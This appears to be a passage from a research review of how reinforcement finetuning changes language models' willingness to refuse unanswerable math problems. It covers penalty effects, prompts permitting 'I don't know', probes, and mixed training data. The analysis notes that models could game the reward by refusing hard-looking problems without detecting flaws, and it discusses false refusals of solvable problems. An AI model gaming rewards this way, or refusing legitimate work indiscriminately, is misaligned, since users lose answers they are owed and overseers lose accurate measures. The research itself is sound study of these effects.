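Qwen3-1.7B's results on mazes fit this closely. Before training, it solved none of the solvable mazes but correctly labelled 86% of the easy unsolvable mazes and 80% of the hard ones. It was probably calling most mazes unsolvable. The easy and hard maze datasets account for 24 of the 41.7 points in its overall detection rate.

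After solvable-only training without the penalty, the model's scores on solvable and unsolvable mazes averaged 47% for the easy set and 40% for the hard one. If it still solved no mazes, it detected about 94% of the unsolvable ones in the easy set and about 80% in the hard set. With the penalty, the model solved no mazes in either set, detected no unsolvable ones, and never replied "Beyond my capabilities", so it was giving wrong answers instead of refusing.

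Qwen3-4B could solve some problems in every dataset before training, which may be why the penalty did less damage. Its overall detection rate rose to 44.4% with the penalty. But it detected only 12.5% of impossible Game24 puzzles (which ask for an arithmetic expression equal to 24), compared with 92% when trained without the penalty.

The two runs differed only in the reward for labeling a solvable problem "unsolvable". The penalty could have caused the reversal only if the Qwen3 models sometimes used that label on solvable problems during training. They must therefore have made some false refusals, even though their detection of unsolvable problems rose in the run without the penalty.

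### The size of a penalty matters less than its sign

Peng and colleagues also tried penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 on Qwen3-4B with unsolvable problems in the training mix. After 40 steps, averaged over two training runs, overall detection was 75.8%, 72.0% and 69.4%, respectively, and accuracy on solvable problems was 47.0%, 47.4% and 47.9%. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 2 lowered detection by about 6 points and raised accuracy by less than 1 point.

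Dividing by the group's standard deviation helps explain why the effect is so mild. A larger penalty also increases the spread of the rewards, so the division cancels part of the increase in the penalty. In the table above, changing the penalty from −0.5 to −2 raises the push against refusing by 57%, but the change makes no difference in a group with no right answer.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, analyse the mirror image, in which a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points and a refusal scores 0. A rational test-taker should then answer only when its chance of being right exceeds

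$$t = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

which is the rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for exams, written in terms of the penalty. At $\lambda = 4.5$ the threshold is 0.82. But when a model refuses almost everything, a GRPO group rarely contains more than one answer. In a group of eight, that answer gets +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Training then acts as though the penalty were 1 and the threshold 0.5, so it encourages answers with a 60% chance of being right, which the designer meant to discourage.

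Penalizing wrong answers can put a model in that state because it raises refusal. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the refusal in the original group of eight gets +0.13 instead of −0.77. Che and colleagues show that if answering everything loses points on average, a model can drift towards refusing everything, including questions it could have answered. In their tests, this happened within ten training steps. The usual penalty for drifting from a reference model does not prevent this, because its effect weakens as refusal becomes nearly certain. Training only on solvable problems with such a reward could therefore raise refusal on unanswerable problems without making the model better at recognizing them.

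### What the penalty does with unsolvable problems in the mix

Peng and colleagues did not intend the penalty for solvable-only training. They added it because a weak model might otherwise call everything unsolvable. Suppose the model believes a problem is unsolvable with probability $u$, and would solve it with probability $p$ if it has a solution. With a penalty of $c$ for a false "unsolvable", an attempt has the higher expected reward when

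$$u < \frac{p+c}{1+p+c}$$

For a model with $p = 0.1$, the limit is 0.09 without a penalty and 0.375 with a penalty of 0.5. Without the penalty, refusing would have the higher expected reward even if the model thought there was only a 10% chance that the problem was unsolvable.

That argument depends on the training set containing unsolvable problems, where the label can earn a reward of 1. In solvable-only training the label never earns a reward, so the penalty lowers the reward for a reply that already had no benefit.

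The next table gives the results for Qwen3-4B. The AIME column uses the version of the paper with the higher rates.

| Training | Steps | Unsolvable puzzles detected | Unsolvable AIME problems detected | Solvable problems solved, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 43% | 25% | 43% |
| Solvable-only | 120 | 69% | 35% | 58% |
| Solvable-only, with penalty | 120 | 51% | 18% | 65% |
| With unsolvable problems | 120 | 94% | 62% | 61% |
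| With unsolvable problems and penalty | 120 | 90% | 55% | 63% |
| Full method, longer run | 320 | 95% | 62% | 69% |

The penalty was meant to stop the model from refusing every problem, but in this ablation the model trained on the mix without it still solved 61% of solvable problems. Adding the penalty raised solvable accuracy by 2 points and lowered detection of unsolvable problems by about 4 points on puzzles and 7 on AIME. Qwen3-1.7B, a weaker starting model that might have benefited more from the penalty, also had a higher average of solvable accuracy and detection without it, at 54.0% against 50.3%.

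Unsolvable training problems made a bigger difference to the Llama model. After 120 steps of training with these problems and the penalty, it detected 46.3% of unsolvable problems, compared with 4.1% after solvable-only training. Accuracy on solvable problems was almost the same (40.1% and 39.6%, respectively). In a longer run of about 400 steps, the model reached 58.9% detection and 51.3% accuracy.

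### Why refusal may have risen in Qwen3

Learning to solve problems might explain why Qwen3-4B got better at detecting impossible ones on the easy mazes, where its accuracy rose from 33% to 89% and its detection from 56% to 77%. It doesn't explain the result on Game24, where detection jumped from 17% to 92% while accuracy on solvable puzzles rose only from 81% to 83%. That dataset accounts for nearly half of the model's overall rise in detection. Accuracy on solvable AIME problems also barely changed, from 67.9% to 68.3%. The Llama model's detection collapsed even though its accuracy more than doubled, from 15.9% to 39.6%.

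More specifically, training may have taught Qwen3 to finish its searches. To show that a Game24 puzzle is impossible, a model has to rule out every combination of the numbers. The starting model might often have kept searching until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens, which would count as failing to detect that the puzzle was impossible. Unfinished replies also get no reward on solvable problems, so training would favour reaching a conclusion. This explanation is untested, but counting unfinished replies before and after training would be an easy check.

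The reward for admitting difficulty is another possible explanation, also untested. A run without that reward would show how much it contributed. If the Llama run also had the reward, it can't be the whole explanation, though it may have had a different effect there. GRPO can only reinforce replies that the model sometimes samples, so the reward would have had no effect on a model that never wrote "Beyond my capabilities".

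The Llama model might instead have called solvable problems unsolvable more often than the other two models did before training, so that training penalized more false refusals. Its low starting accuracy is consistent with this, but accuracy doesn't distinguish false refusals from wrong answers. The false refusal rates of all three models before training would help test this explanation.

Bottman and Oblomkov give a way to think about how such a habit spreads between problems. If $x_j$ is the log-odds of giving a certain verdict on problem $j$, then to a first approximation one training step changes it by

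$$\Delta x_j \approx \eta \sum_i P_i \,\langle \nabla x_i, \nabla x_j \rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $P_i$ is the push towards that verdict on training problem $i$, and the inner product measures how similarly the model's parameters affect the verdict on the two problems. If the inner products between solvable and unsolvable problems are mostly positive, pushing against "unsolvable" on solvable problems also lowers it on unsolvable ones.

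Their experiments on code show that this spillover can be large. They rewarded two models for finding a bug and giving a working counterexample, or for calling a program correct. When trying to find a bug had three times the expected reward of saying "correct", one model said "correct" for only 45% of correct programs and the other for 52%. When it had only twice the expected reward, the models did about as well on correct programs as before training.

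This mechanism fits the Llama result and the effect of the penalty on Qwen3-1.7B. By itself, it would also lower refusal in the other Qwen3 runs. But the models that Bottman and Oblomkov finetuned for those tasks state their verdict first, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before reaching one. Changes in that reasoning could outweigh the direct effect on the final label.

### Model families and sizes

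The results so far come from different tests, so only the directions of the changes can be compared, not their sizes. The first two rows below come from Shi and colleagues, the third from *Abstain-R1*, the next three from Peng and colleagues, and the last two from the Tülu 3 checkpoints that Kirichenko and colleagues tested.

| Starting model | Test | Refusal before | Refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|
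| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | UMWP | 30% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average of three sets | 0–20% | 0–5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Eight subjects | 9% or 52%, depending on the baseline | 4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, no penalty | AIME | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen3-4B, no penalty | AIME | 15% | 24% |
| Distilled Llama3-8B, no penalty | AIME | 39% | 10% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 20 datasets | 53% | 51% |
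| Tülu 3 70B | 20 datasets | 67% | 66% |

A model's developer is a poor predictor of whether training raises or lowers refusal. Refusal fell in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and rose in its Qwen3 models. It fell in every Llama-based model, but the drop ranged from 1 to 30 points, and those models had very different earlier training.

The comparison within Peng and colleagues' experiment is the most informative, because the training data and reward were apparently the same for all three models. The results make it likely that the starting model can determine whether refusal rises or falls. But the Llama model differs from the Qwen3 pair in family, size and earlier training, so the comparison can't show which feature is responsible. It also doesn't explain why refusal moved in opposite directions in Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, because the two studies trained their models differently. Shi and colleagues used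 PPO, competition mathematics and a plain 0/1 reward, while Peng and colleagues used GRPO, mostly puzzles and probably a reward for admitting difficulty.

There is even less evidence about scale. Without the penalty, overall detection rose by 27 points in Qwen3-1.7B and 24 points in Qwen3-4B, a difference too small to show a trend. With the penalty, the smaller model lost nearly all its refusals and the larger one did not. But each size was run only once, and the gap may reflect how many training problems each model could solve. Above 8 billion parameters, the only before-and-after result is a fall of about a point in Tülu 3 70B. A proper test would train several sizes of Qwen3 on competition mathematics with the plain 0/1 reward, repeat each run with different random seeds, and do the same with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

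## Whether the drop survives a prompt that permits "I don't know"

Refusal fell after training in all four models that Shi and colleagues tested, even though every question ended with "If you don't know the answer, reply with \boxed{I don't know.}" This suggests that the drop doesn't happen only because the prompt seems to require an answer.

The paper mentions this sentence when describing its training data and doesn't say whether the test before training also used it. It almost certainly did, because the scoring rule accepted only the exact words "I don't know." in a box, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced them on 30% of the UMWP problems before training. A model would be very unlikely to use that exact form so often unless the prompt supplied it.

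The prompts in the solvable-only runs very probably also included the sentence permitting "I don't know", since Shi and colleagues write that their runs differed only in the composition of the training data. Using it in every prompt also made sense. If it had appeared only with unanswerable problems, models trained on a mixture could have learned to refuse whenever they saw it, without reading the problem.

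A solvable-only run therefore showed the model this permission 204,800 times, and answering "I don't know" never earned a reward. This may have made the drop larger, because the permission makes the model refuse more often during training, so training discourages more refusals. By the end of the run, the model may have learned to ignore the sentence that grants permission.

Refusal does not always drop when models are allowed to refuse during training. Peng and colleagues also let their models answer "unsolvable" throughout training, and refusal rose in the two Qwen3 models but fell in the Llama model.

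### What the sentence permits

The condition "if you don't know the answer" fits defective problems poorly. A model that has assumed there were 18 numbers on the blackboard and calculated that the erased one was 37 has an answer, so the permission, read literally, doesn't apply to it.

*Abstain-R1* uses a prompt that requests the same boxed reply, but only if the model finds the question unanswerable. With that prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 71.2% of the unanswerable SelfAware questions, the same rate as on the Wizwand leaderboard and far above the rate Shi and colleagues found. Both prompts permitted "I don't know", so a drop measured with such permission could depend heavily on how the prompt words it, even if wording explains only part of this gap.

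*Abstain-R1* also provides evidence on how good this model's refusals were before training, which Shi and colleagues left open. On the mathematics problems in the *Abstain-R1* test, the model refused 39.9% of the unanswerable ones and only 0.6% of the solvable ones. If it was about as discriminating under the other prompt, then its fall from 30% to 8% on UMWP was mostly a loss of well-placed refusals rather than indiscriminate ones. However, some of the test's mathematics problems have very obvious gaps, so they are easier to tell from solvable problems than the harder SUM problems are.

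### Permission added only at test time

Kirichenko and colleagues tested a system prompt, a block of standing instructions placed before the user's question. The prompt does much more than permit the model to say "I don't know". It tells the model to give that response instead of guessing when there is too little evidence for a definite answer, and to ask for clarification if a question is nonsensical, underspecified or based on a wrong assumption.

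With the prompt, abstention rose in both standard and reasoning models, without a significant loss of precision. The sizes of the increases appear only in charts. Kirichenko and colleagues think the prompt is useful in practice but unlikely to fix the models' poor reasoning about uncertainty. The prompt describes several situations that their benchmark covers, including stereotyping and out-of-date knowledge, so it may work less well on questions its writers did not anticipate. Their judge counts a sufficiently cautious answer as an abstention, so some of the increase may come from answers with added caveats.

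Xiros and colleagues varied how strongly the prompt hinted that a ReliableMath problem was unsolvable. Their standard prompt asks for a step-by-step solution. The "aware" prompt adds that the model may instead state that the problem is unsolvable, which is close to pure permission. The "biased" prompt adds that the problem is very likely unsolvable, and the "conditioned" prompt also specifies whether to expect a contradiction or a missing premise. Every model refused more unsolvable problems with each stronger hint. False refusals, meaning refusals of solvable problems, rose much less and stayed low, even under the biased prompt. The conditioned prompt has no false refusal rate because it makes sense only for unsolvable problems.

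The related study by Zoumpoulidi and colleagues used a stronger "aware" prompt, which tells the model to check whether the problem is solvable before solving it. With the standard prompt, only the two Qwen3 models refused a substantial share of the unsolvable problems, about 25%. The aware prompt raised refusal sharply in every model. But with this prompt, the Gemma and Qwen3 models wrongly refused solvable problems more often in French and Greek than in English.

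They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether a problem is solvable. The table shows how often the probe's prediction matched each model's written verdict on unsolvable problems in English.

| Model | Standard prompt | Aware prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.271 | 0.762 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.484 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.509 | 0.796 |
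| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.400 | 0.510 |

These figures measure how often the probe and the verdict agree, including when both wrongly label a problem solvable, so they are not refusal rates. But for Gemma's agreement to rise by 49 points, the aware prompt must have changed either the verdict or the probe's prediction on at least 49% of the problems.

In most cases, the change was probably in the model's verdict. Xiros and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether the problem was solvable and another to predict the verdict the model would give. When they switched Gemma from the standard prompt to their milder aware prompt, the solvability probe's prediction changed in 8.6% of cases and the verdict probe's in 36.6%. This suggests that permission mainly affects whether the model states that a problem is unsolvable, and has less effect on how it represents the problem internally.

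A probe can detect information that the model never uses in choosing its reply, so probe results alone don't show that the model knew a problem was unanswerable. When Xiros and colleagues pushed the activations of Gemma and Llama along the directions their probes had found, the internal signals changed but refusal rates stayed the same. The same intervention did raise refusal in the two Qwen3 instruction models. The evidence for unexpressed knowledge is therefore stronger for Qwen3 than for Gemma, even though Gemma's rise in agreement was more striking.

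### Reasoning models that have permission and still do not refuse

Models trained to reason at length often answer unanswerable problems even when the prompt permits "I don't know". In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five such models a more explicit instruction than the four-model experiment used. The models were told to add no assumptions, and to reply "I don't know" with a reason if they believed that a problem lacked information or was unsolvable. They were tested on 284 unanswerable problems from SUM and 300 from UMWP, along with as many answerable ones.

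| Model | SUM: refused | UMWP: refused | UMWP: answerable problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 30.7% | 77.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 47.7% | 90.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 49.7% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 80.0% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 82.3% | 94.3% |

Liu and colleagues do not give false refusal rates, but the last column puts an upper limit on them. The Qwen3 models refused at most 6% of the answerable UMWP problems and at least 80% of the unanswerable ones, so their refusals were selective. The limit for the distilled Llama model is 22%, so it may have refused more indiscriminately.

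Many of the failures were unfinished replies. On SUM, 55.3% of the distilled Llama model's replies reached the 10,000-token limit without a conclusion, about twice the 27.8% that gave an invented answer. For Qwen3-8B the shares were 36.3% and 16.6%. In the example that Liu and colleagues print, the model repeatedly returns to an undefined operation and writes that it is undefined, but never stops. This matters for before-and-after tests because training can change the length of a model's reasoning. If more replies reach the limit, the refusal rate falls even though the model isn't answering a larger share of the unanswerable problems.

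To see whether the models could have refused earlier, Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed attempts at intermediate points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the endless attempts, the model gave a correct "I don't know" at at least one of these points. This test is generous because a long attempt has many stopping points and one success was enough. When interrupted, the models could also often explain the flaw, but only after the researchers had asked why the question was unanswerable, which revealed that it was.

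An instruction inserted during the reasoning worked much better than permission at the start. Liu and colleagues trained a probe on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable SUM questions to detect when a model was working on an unanswerable one. When the probe detected one, they inserted a strict instruction to stop and reply "I don't know" if the solution depended on missing information, and allowed the model to finish early. Refusal on SUM rose from 16.9% to 60.9% in the distilled Llama model and from 54.2% to 78.2% in Qwen3-14B, while accuracy on the answerable SUM problems fell by 1 to 2 points in both. So a low refusal rate under ordinary permission doesn't show that a model has lost the ability to refuse. However, the method involved more than a change of prompt, because the probe was trained on labelled examples of the same kind as the test.

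### One example of a refusal

A prompt can also include an example of a refusal. *Abstain-R1* compares its default prompt, which already permits "I don't know", with a version that adds five worked examples (one unanswerable, four answerable). This separates the effect of the examples from the effect of permission. The results cover all eight subjects in the test.

| Qwen2.5 Instruct model | Unanswerable: refused | Solvable: refused | Solvable: correct | Unanswerable: refused and correctly explained |
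|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, permission only | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% | 0.6% |
| 3B, with examples | 59.2% | 23.2% | 50.4% | 44.4% |
| 7B, permission only | 47.2% | 12.7% | 62.4% | 2.3% |
| 7B, with examples | 45.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% | 36.7% |
| 32B, permission only | 56.9% | 11.5% | 71.9% | 30.7% |
| 32B, with examples | 66.2% | 15.0% | 70.8% | 60.1% |

When the prompt only permitted "I don't know", the 3B model refused solvable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones. The examples raised correct refusals by 50 points and false refusals by only 4, so they did much more than make the model refuse more often in general. The single refusal among them probably showed the model how to express a judgement it could already make, perhaps including the required format, since one refusal could hardly have taught it to find flaws in eight subjects. Counting the replies that pointed out a flaw without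 putting "I don't know" in the box would test this.

With the examples, the 7B model refused no more often but explained its refusals far better. The 32B model improved on both measures, though its false refusals also rose by 3.5 points. With one model at each size, this is weak evidence about scale, but it shows that the benefit of examples can range from nothing to very large within one model family.

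The 3B result makes the drop in *Abstain-R1* harder to interpret. Under the default prompt, the version trained without unanswerable data refused 4.4% of unanswerable problems, 5 points below the original model. With the five examples, the original model refused 59.2%, but *Abstain-R1* gives no result for the trained version. That version's refusal rate with the examples could be nearly as high, leaving almost no drop, or it could stay near 4%, making the drop about 55 points.

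### Measuring the drop with and without permission

Most of these prompting experiments tested models only after training. They show that a prompt can raise refusal, but not that it cancels the effect of training, because the same prompt might have raised refusal just as much before training.

To find out, researchers would need to test both the starting checkpoint and the trained model, each with and without permission, on the same problems. Let $b_0$ and $a_0$ be the refusal rates before and after training without permission, and $b_1$ and $a_1$ the rates with it. The quantity of interest is the difference between the two drops:

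$$(b_0 - a_0) - (b_1 - a_1)$$

If this value is zero, permission leaves the drop unchanged. If it is positive, permission shrinks the drop, and if it is negative, permission enlarges it. The rates in the next table are invented.

| Invented result | Without permission | Drop | With permission | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission cancels the drop | 20% → 5% | 15 points | 50% → 50% | 0 points |
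| The drop survives | 20% → 5% | 15 points | 50% → 35% | 15 points |
| The drop is larger with permission | 5% → 1% | 4 points | 50% → 10% | 40 points |

Permission raises the trained model's refusal rate in all three rows, from 5% to 50%, from 5% to 35% and from 1% to 10%, but it removes the drop in only one. All three would look like successes for prompting to someone who tested only the trained models. The last row is a real possibility after training on only solvable problems with permission in every prompt, because the model has had so much practice at not using that permission.

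Whether the drop survives can also depend on whether it is measured in absolute or relative terms. In the middle row, the absolute drop is 15 points with or without permission, but the relative drop is 75% without permission and 30% with it. Researchers should therefore choose the measure before they see the results. They also need enough problems, because the comparison combines the uncertainty of four rates. With 600 independent problems, the difference between the drops in the middle row would have a margin of error of about 7 points either way. With 47 problems, the margin would be about 24 points, too wide to tell whether the drop survives. Using the same problems in all four tests would usually narrow these margins.

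If the prompt never mentions "I don't know", a scoring rule that counts only a boxed "I don't know" as a refusal will give a rate near zero both before and after training, even if training lowered refusal. A judge that recognizes other wordings would avoid this. The four tests should also include solvable problems, since permission to say "I don't know" could restore refusals without restoring the model's ability to refuse the right problems.

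Experiments so far supply parts of the comparison between prompts that permit "I don't know" and prompts that don't. Shi and colleagues permitted it and found that refusal fell from 30% to 8% in the clearest case. Kirichenko and colleagues found a drop from 53% to 51% in Tülu 3 8B in their main tests, which did not use the special system prompt. Subtracting one drop from the other would be meaningless because the models, training, questions and scoring all differ.

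Xiros and colleagues come closer, since they gave the same prompts to instruction-tuned and reasoning models from the same families. Switching from the standard to the aware prompt changed the verdict probe's prediction in 31.3% of cases for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 43.7% for the reasoning version, and in 31.6% and 40.0% for the 30B pair. Reasoning models may therefore respond to permission to say "I don't know" at least as strongly as their instruction-tuned counterparts, which would point to a smaller drop in refusal when the prompt gives that permission. But the figures count changes in either direction, and they measure the probe's predictions, not the models' written verdicts. The models in each pair are also separate releases, not two checkpoints from one reinforcement finetuning run.

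If Shi and colleagues still have their four solvable-only models, they could retest them and the four starting checkpoints without the permission sentence, using a judge to score all the replies. A test with the permission reworded would show whether the models had learned to ignore one sentence or had become less willing to refuse in general. Only measuring the effect of permission during training would require new training runs, with the sentence removed from the training prompts and everything else unchanged.

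## Adding unanswerable problems to the training data

Shi and colleagues tested whether reinforcement finetuning lowers refusal regardless of the problems used, by replacing 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the solvable training problems with unanswerable rewrites from o3-mini. They kept the same starting checkpoints, PPO settings, 200 steps and permission to reply "I don't know". On an unanswerable problem, that reply earned a reward of 1 and any other reply earned 0. The reward rule for solvable problems did not change.

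The table compares the solvable-only run with the 10% run for each model.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, UMWP | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.00 → 0.79 |
| Refusal, SUM | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.75 |
| Refusal, SelfAware | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.01 → 0.70 |
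| Accuracy, GSM8K | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.83 → 0.79 |
| Accuracy, MATH-500 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.43 → 0.40 |
| Accuracy, OlympiadBench | 0.25 → 0.23 | 0.25 → 0.23 | 0.23 → 0.22 | 0.11 → 0.09 |
| Accuracy, Minerva | 0.24 → 0.22 | 0.23 → 0.19 | 0.17 → 0.17 | 0.17 → 0.19 |
| Accuracy, AMC 2023 | 0.55 → 0.47 | 0.57 → 0.50 | 0.57 → 0.47 | 0.15 → 0.12 |

In three of the models, refusal rose by about 70 to 90 percentage points on every set. Chance differences between single runs are very unlikely to explain increases that large. The 1.5B model's refusal rate on mathematics hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data. Its average rate across the three refusal sets was then about 90%, and it reached 95% when unanswerable problems made up half the data.

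Making 1% of the training problems unanswerable did little for any model, perhaps because it produced too few refusals to reward. At that share, a step of 1,024 problems includes about ten unanswerable ones. A model that refuses 5% of those produces one rewarded refusal every two steps, or about 100 in the whole run. If 10% of the problems are unanswerable, the same model produces about five per step. A model that starts out refusing far less often needs a larger share to start learning to refuse, which may have held back the 1.5B model. As a model refuses more of these problems, it earns more reward for refusing, so its refusal rate can rise abruptly.

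### The cost in accuracy

When 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, accuracy on AMC 2023 fell by 0.03 to 0.10, but that test has only 40 problems, so 0.10 is four problems. The largest fall was in the 1.5B model. That model refused only 1% of the unanswerable SUM problems, so false refusals are an unlikely cause, and much of the fall may be due to chance. The fall of 0.05 on GSM8K in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is better evidence of a real loss of accuracy, because it amounts to about 66 of 1,320 problems.

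Accuracy dropped more when half the training problems were unanswerable. Average accuracy fell from about 0.55 to 0.45 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.36 to 0.25 in Llama, which lost nearly a third of its correct answers. The 1.5B model fell from about 0.49 to 0.43, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 0.50 and 0.53 at every share of unanswerable problems. The drop may be partly due to models refusing solvable problems and partly due to their having half as many solvable problems to train on.

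The reward gives a reason to expect false refusals at high shares. Suppose a share $s$ of the training problems is unanswerable, and a model that solves answerable problems with probability $p$ cannot tell the two kinds apart. The earlier rule for when an attempt beats a refusal, with the penalty set to zero, then implies that refusing pays better when

$$p < \frac{s}{1-s}$$

The limit is 0.01 at a 1% share, 0.11 at 10%, 0.43 at 30% and 1 at 50%. With half the problems unanswerable, a model that could not spot flaws would do best by refusing everything, unless it solved every solvable problem. All four models still solved many problems, so none of them refused everything.

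When 10% of the training problems are unanswerable, refusing has a higher expected reward than answering only on problems that the model would solve less than one time in nine. Competition mathematics has many such problems for models of this size, and refusing them would barely lower accuracy. A model could therefore earn some of the reward by refusing problems that look too hard, without detecting any missing premises.

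### What the matched runs establish about cause

The runs used the same algorithm, number of updates and prompt, and differed only in their training problems, so the change of problems is the best explanation for the gap between 0.01 and 0.81. Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily lower refusal. It raised refusal far above its starting level in three models when the training data included unanswerable problems. Peng and colleagues also got much higher detection with GRPO when they included unsolvable problems.

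However, the comparison does not show why refusal fell in the runs trained only on solvable problems. A strong reward for refusing would raise refusal regardless of what had lowered it. Adding unanswerable problems also changed two things at once, since it both exposed the models to such problems and rewarded them for refusing.

A further run could separate the effect of including unanswerable problems from the effect of rewarding refusal by giving every reply to those problems the same reward. If refusal still collapsed, including the problems would not be enough on its own to preserve it.

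### Diagnosis or a general readiness to refuse

Shi and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the 10% runs. They write that the models learned to use reasoning, and not just "surface-level heuristics", to assess whether a question is answerable. Their main evidence is that training on unanswerable math problems raised refusal on SelfAware, a set of mostly non-mathematical questions, to 0.94 and 0.99 in the two 7B Qwen models.

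However, those rates cover only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 1.00. Testing on the full dataset could have exposed such indiscriminate refusal. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) combined the 1,032 unanswerable questions with 2,337 answerable ones on similar subjects and scored models by F1, which also penalizes refusing answerable questions. Refusing every question in the full set gives an F1 of about 47%, compared with 85% for the human volunteers.

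Even good results on the full set would not show that a model can find a missing premise. Yin and colleagues examined a sample of 100 unanswerable questions, and only 10% were mathematical problems with too many unknowns. Another 27% asked for a personal preference, 25% concerned matters without scientific consensus, 23% were philosophical and 15% speculated about the future. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) argues that recognizing such types is mainly reading comprehension and does not require self-awareness. A model can refuse a question about life on other planets because of its topic, but it can't do this with the blackboard problem, which looks like any other competition problem.

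The results on school mathematics are more favourable to Shi and colleagues, because they show that the models were not refusing at random. After the 10% run, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of the UMWP problems. It refused at most 15% of GSM8K, because it solved the other 85%. Qwen2.5-7B refused at least 81% of the UMWP problems and at most 12% of GSM8K, and Llama refused 79% and at most 21%. The two sets are similar in style, since about two-thirds of the answerable problems in UMWP come from GSM8K.

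On harder problems, accuracy is too low to rule out frequent refusals of solvable problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 23% of OlympiadBench, so it could have refused up to 77% of the problems. It refused 90% of the SUM problems, but it might have refused many of them because they looked difficult, not because it recognized them as unanswerable. Testing the models on the solvable originals of the SUM problems would show how often they refuse similar problems that have answers.

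Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, found that refusal learned this way can depend heavily on the prompt. A quarter of the mathematics problems in their training mixture, which included SUM, were unanswerable. In one experiment, half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, the score on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

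That is hard to reconcile with a general habit of checking whether a problem has an answer and reporting the result. But the model may still have noticed flaws and answered anyway, and the scoring may have missed refusals that were worded differently. GRPO may explain the complete failure. If the model never said "I don't know" without the instruction, GRPO had no refusals to reinforce on half of the training prompts.

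### Noticing a gap and acting on it

The best evidence for some real detection of missing information comes from Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. They used GRPO to train two reasoning models on a mixture of solvable and missing-premise problems, most of them mathematical. The reward was 1 for a correct answer or a justified refusal, and −1 for refusing a solvable problem. A language-model judge checked separately whether the reasoning mentioned the missing information and whether the final reply refused. The tests also covered history, science and medicine.

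| Measure | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-30B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Gap mentioned in the reasoning | 45.3% → 64.7% | 52.9% → 69.4% |
| Final reply refused | 18.6% → 52.7% | 21.1% → 63.6% |
| Refused, as a share of gaps mentioned | 41% → 81% | 40% → 92% |
| Well-defined questions answered | 100% → 99.4% | 100% → 99.0% |

False refusals stayed at 1% or less, so a general readiness to refuse cannot explain the rise. But the well-defined questions were fairly easy for these models, which answered more than 90% of them correctly before training. The false refusal rate could be higher on very hard problems.

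Most of the improvement came from the models refusing more often when they mentioned a gap in the problem. If only the rate of mentioning gaps had changed, refusal would have reached about 27% in the first model and 28% in the second. If only the rate of refusing after mentioning a gap had changed, it would have reached 37% and 49%. The increase in mentions is also hard to interpret, because a model that has learned to refuse may write a justification before refusing.

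A prompt achieved nearly the same result without training. When Gu and colleagues instructed the original models to check for missing information before solving, refusal reached 52.7% and 65.8%, and the models still answered about 99% of the well-defined questions. The models therefore already had much of the ability to tell unanswerable problems from well-defined ones. The experiment did not include a run trained only on solvable problems, so it cannot show whether ordinary mathematics training would have removed that ability.

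### Rewarding a question above a refusal

"I don't know" is safe but often unhelpful. A more useful reply to the blackboard problem would ask whether the list begins with 1, or give the four possible answers with the starting number that leads to each. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, trained models to prefer such replies. About 30% of the training problems lacked a premise, and a language-model judge sorted each reply to these problems into one of five categories.

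| Reply | Training reward | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the missing premise | 1.0 | 100 |
| Gives an answer that depends on the unknown | 0.6 | 75 |
| Refuses | 0.3 | 50 |
| Answers under a stated assumption | −0.3 | 25 |
| Answers without mentioning the gap | −1.0 | 0 |

They compared this method with plain PPO on solvable problems and with PPO that rewarded "I don't know" on unanswerable ones. All three used the same number of solvable training problems. The next table shows average test scores on UMWP, SUM and MPB, their own set of 274 missing-premise problems.

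| Model | Training | MPB | UMWP | SUM | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Before reinforcement | 22.8 | 33.5 | 20.5 | 83.7% |
| | Solvable-only | 8.7 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 93.9% |
| | "I don't know" rewarded | 48.7 | 45.7 | 43.0 | 88.0% |
| | Asking rewarded most | 51.7 | 51.5 | 46.9 | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | Before reinforcement | 29.2 | 43.9 | 28.1 | 88.0% |
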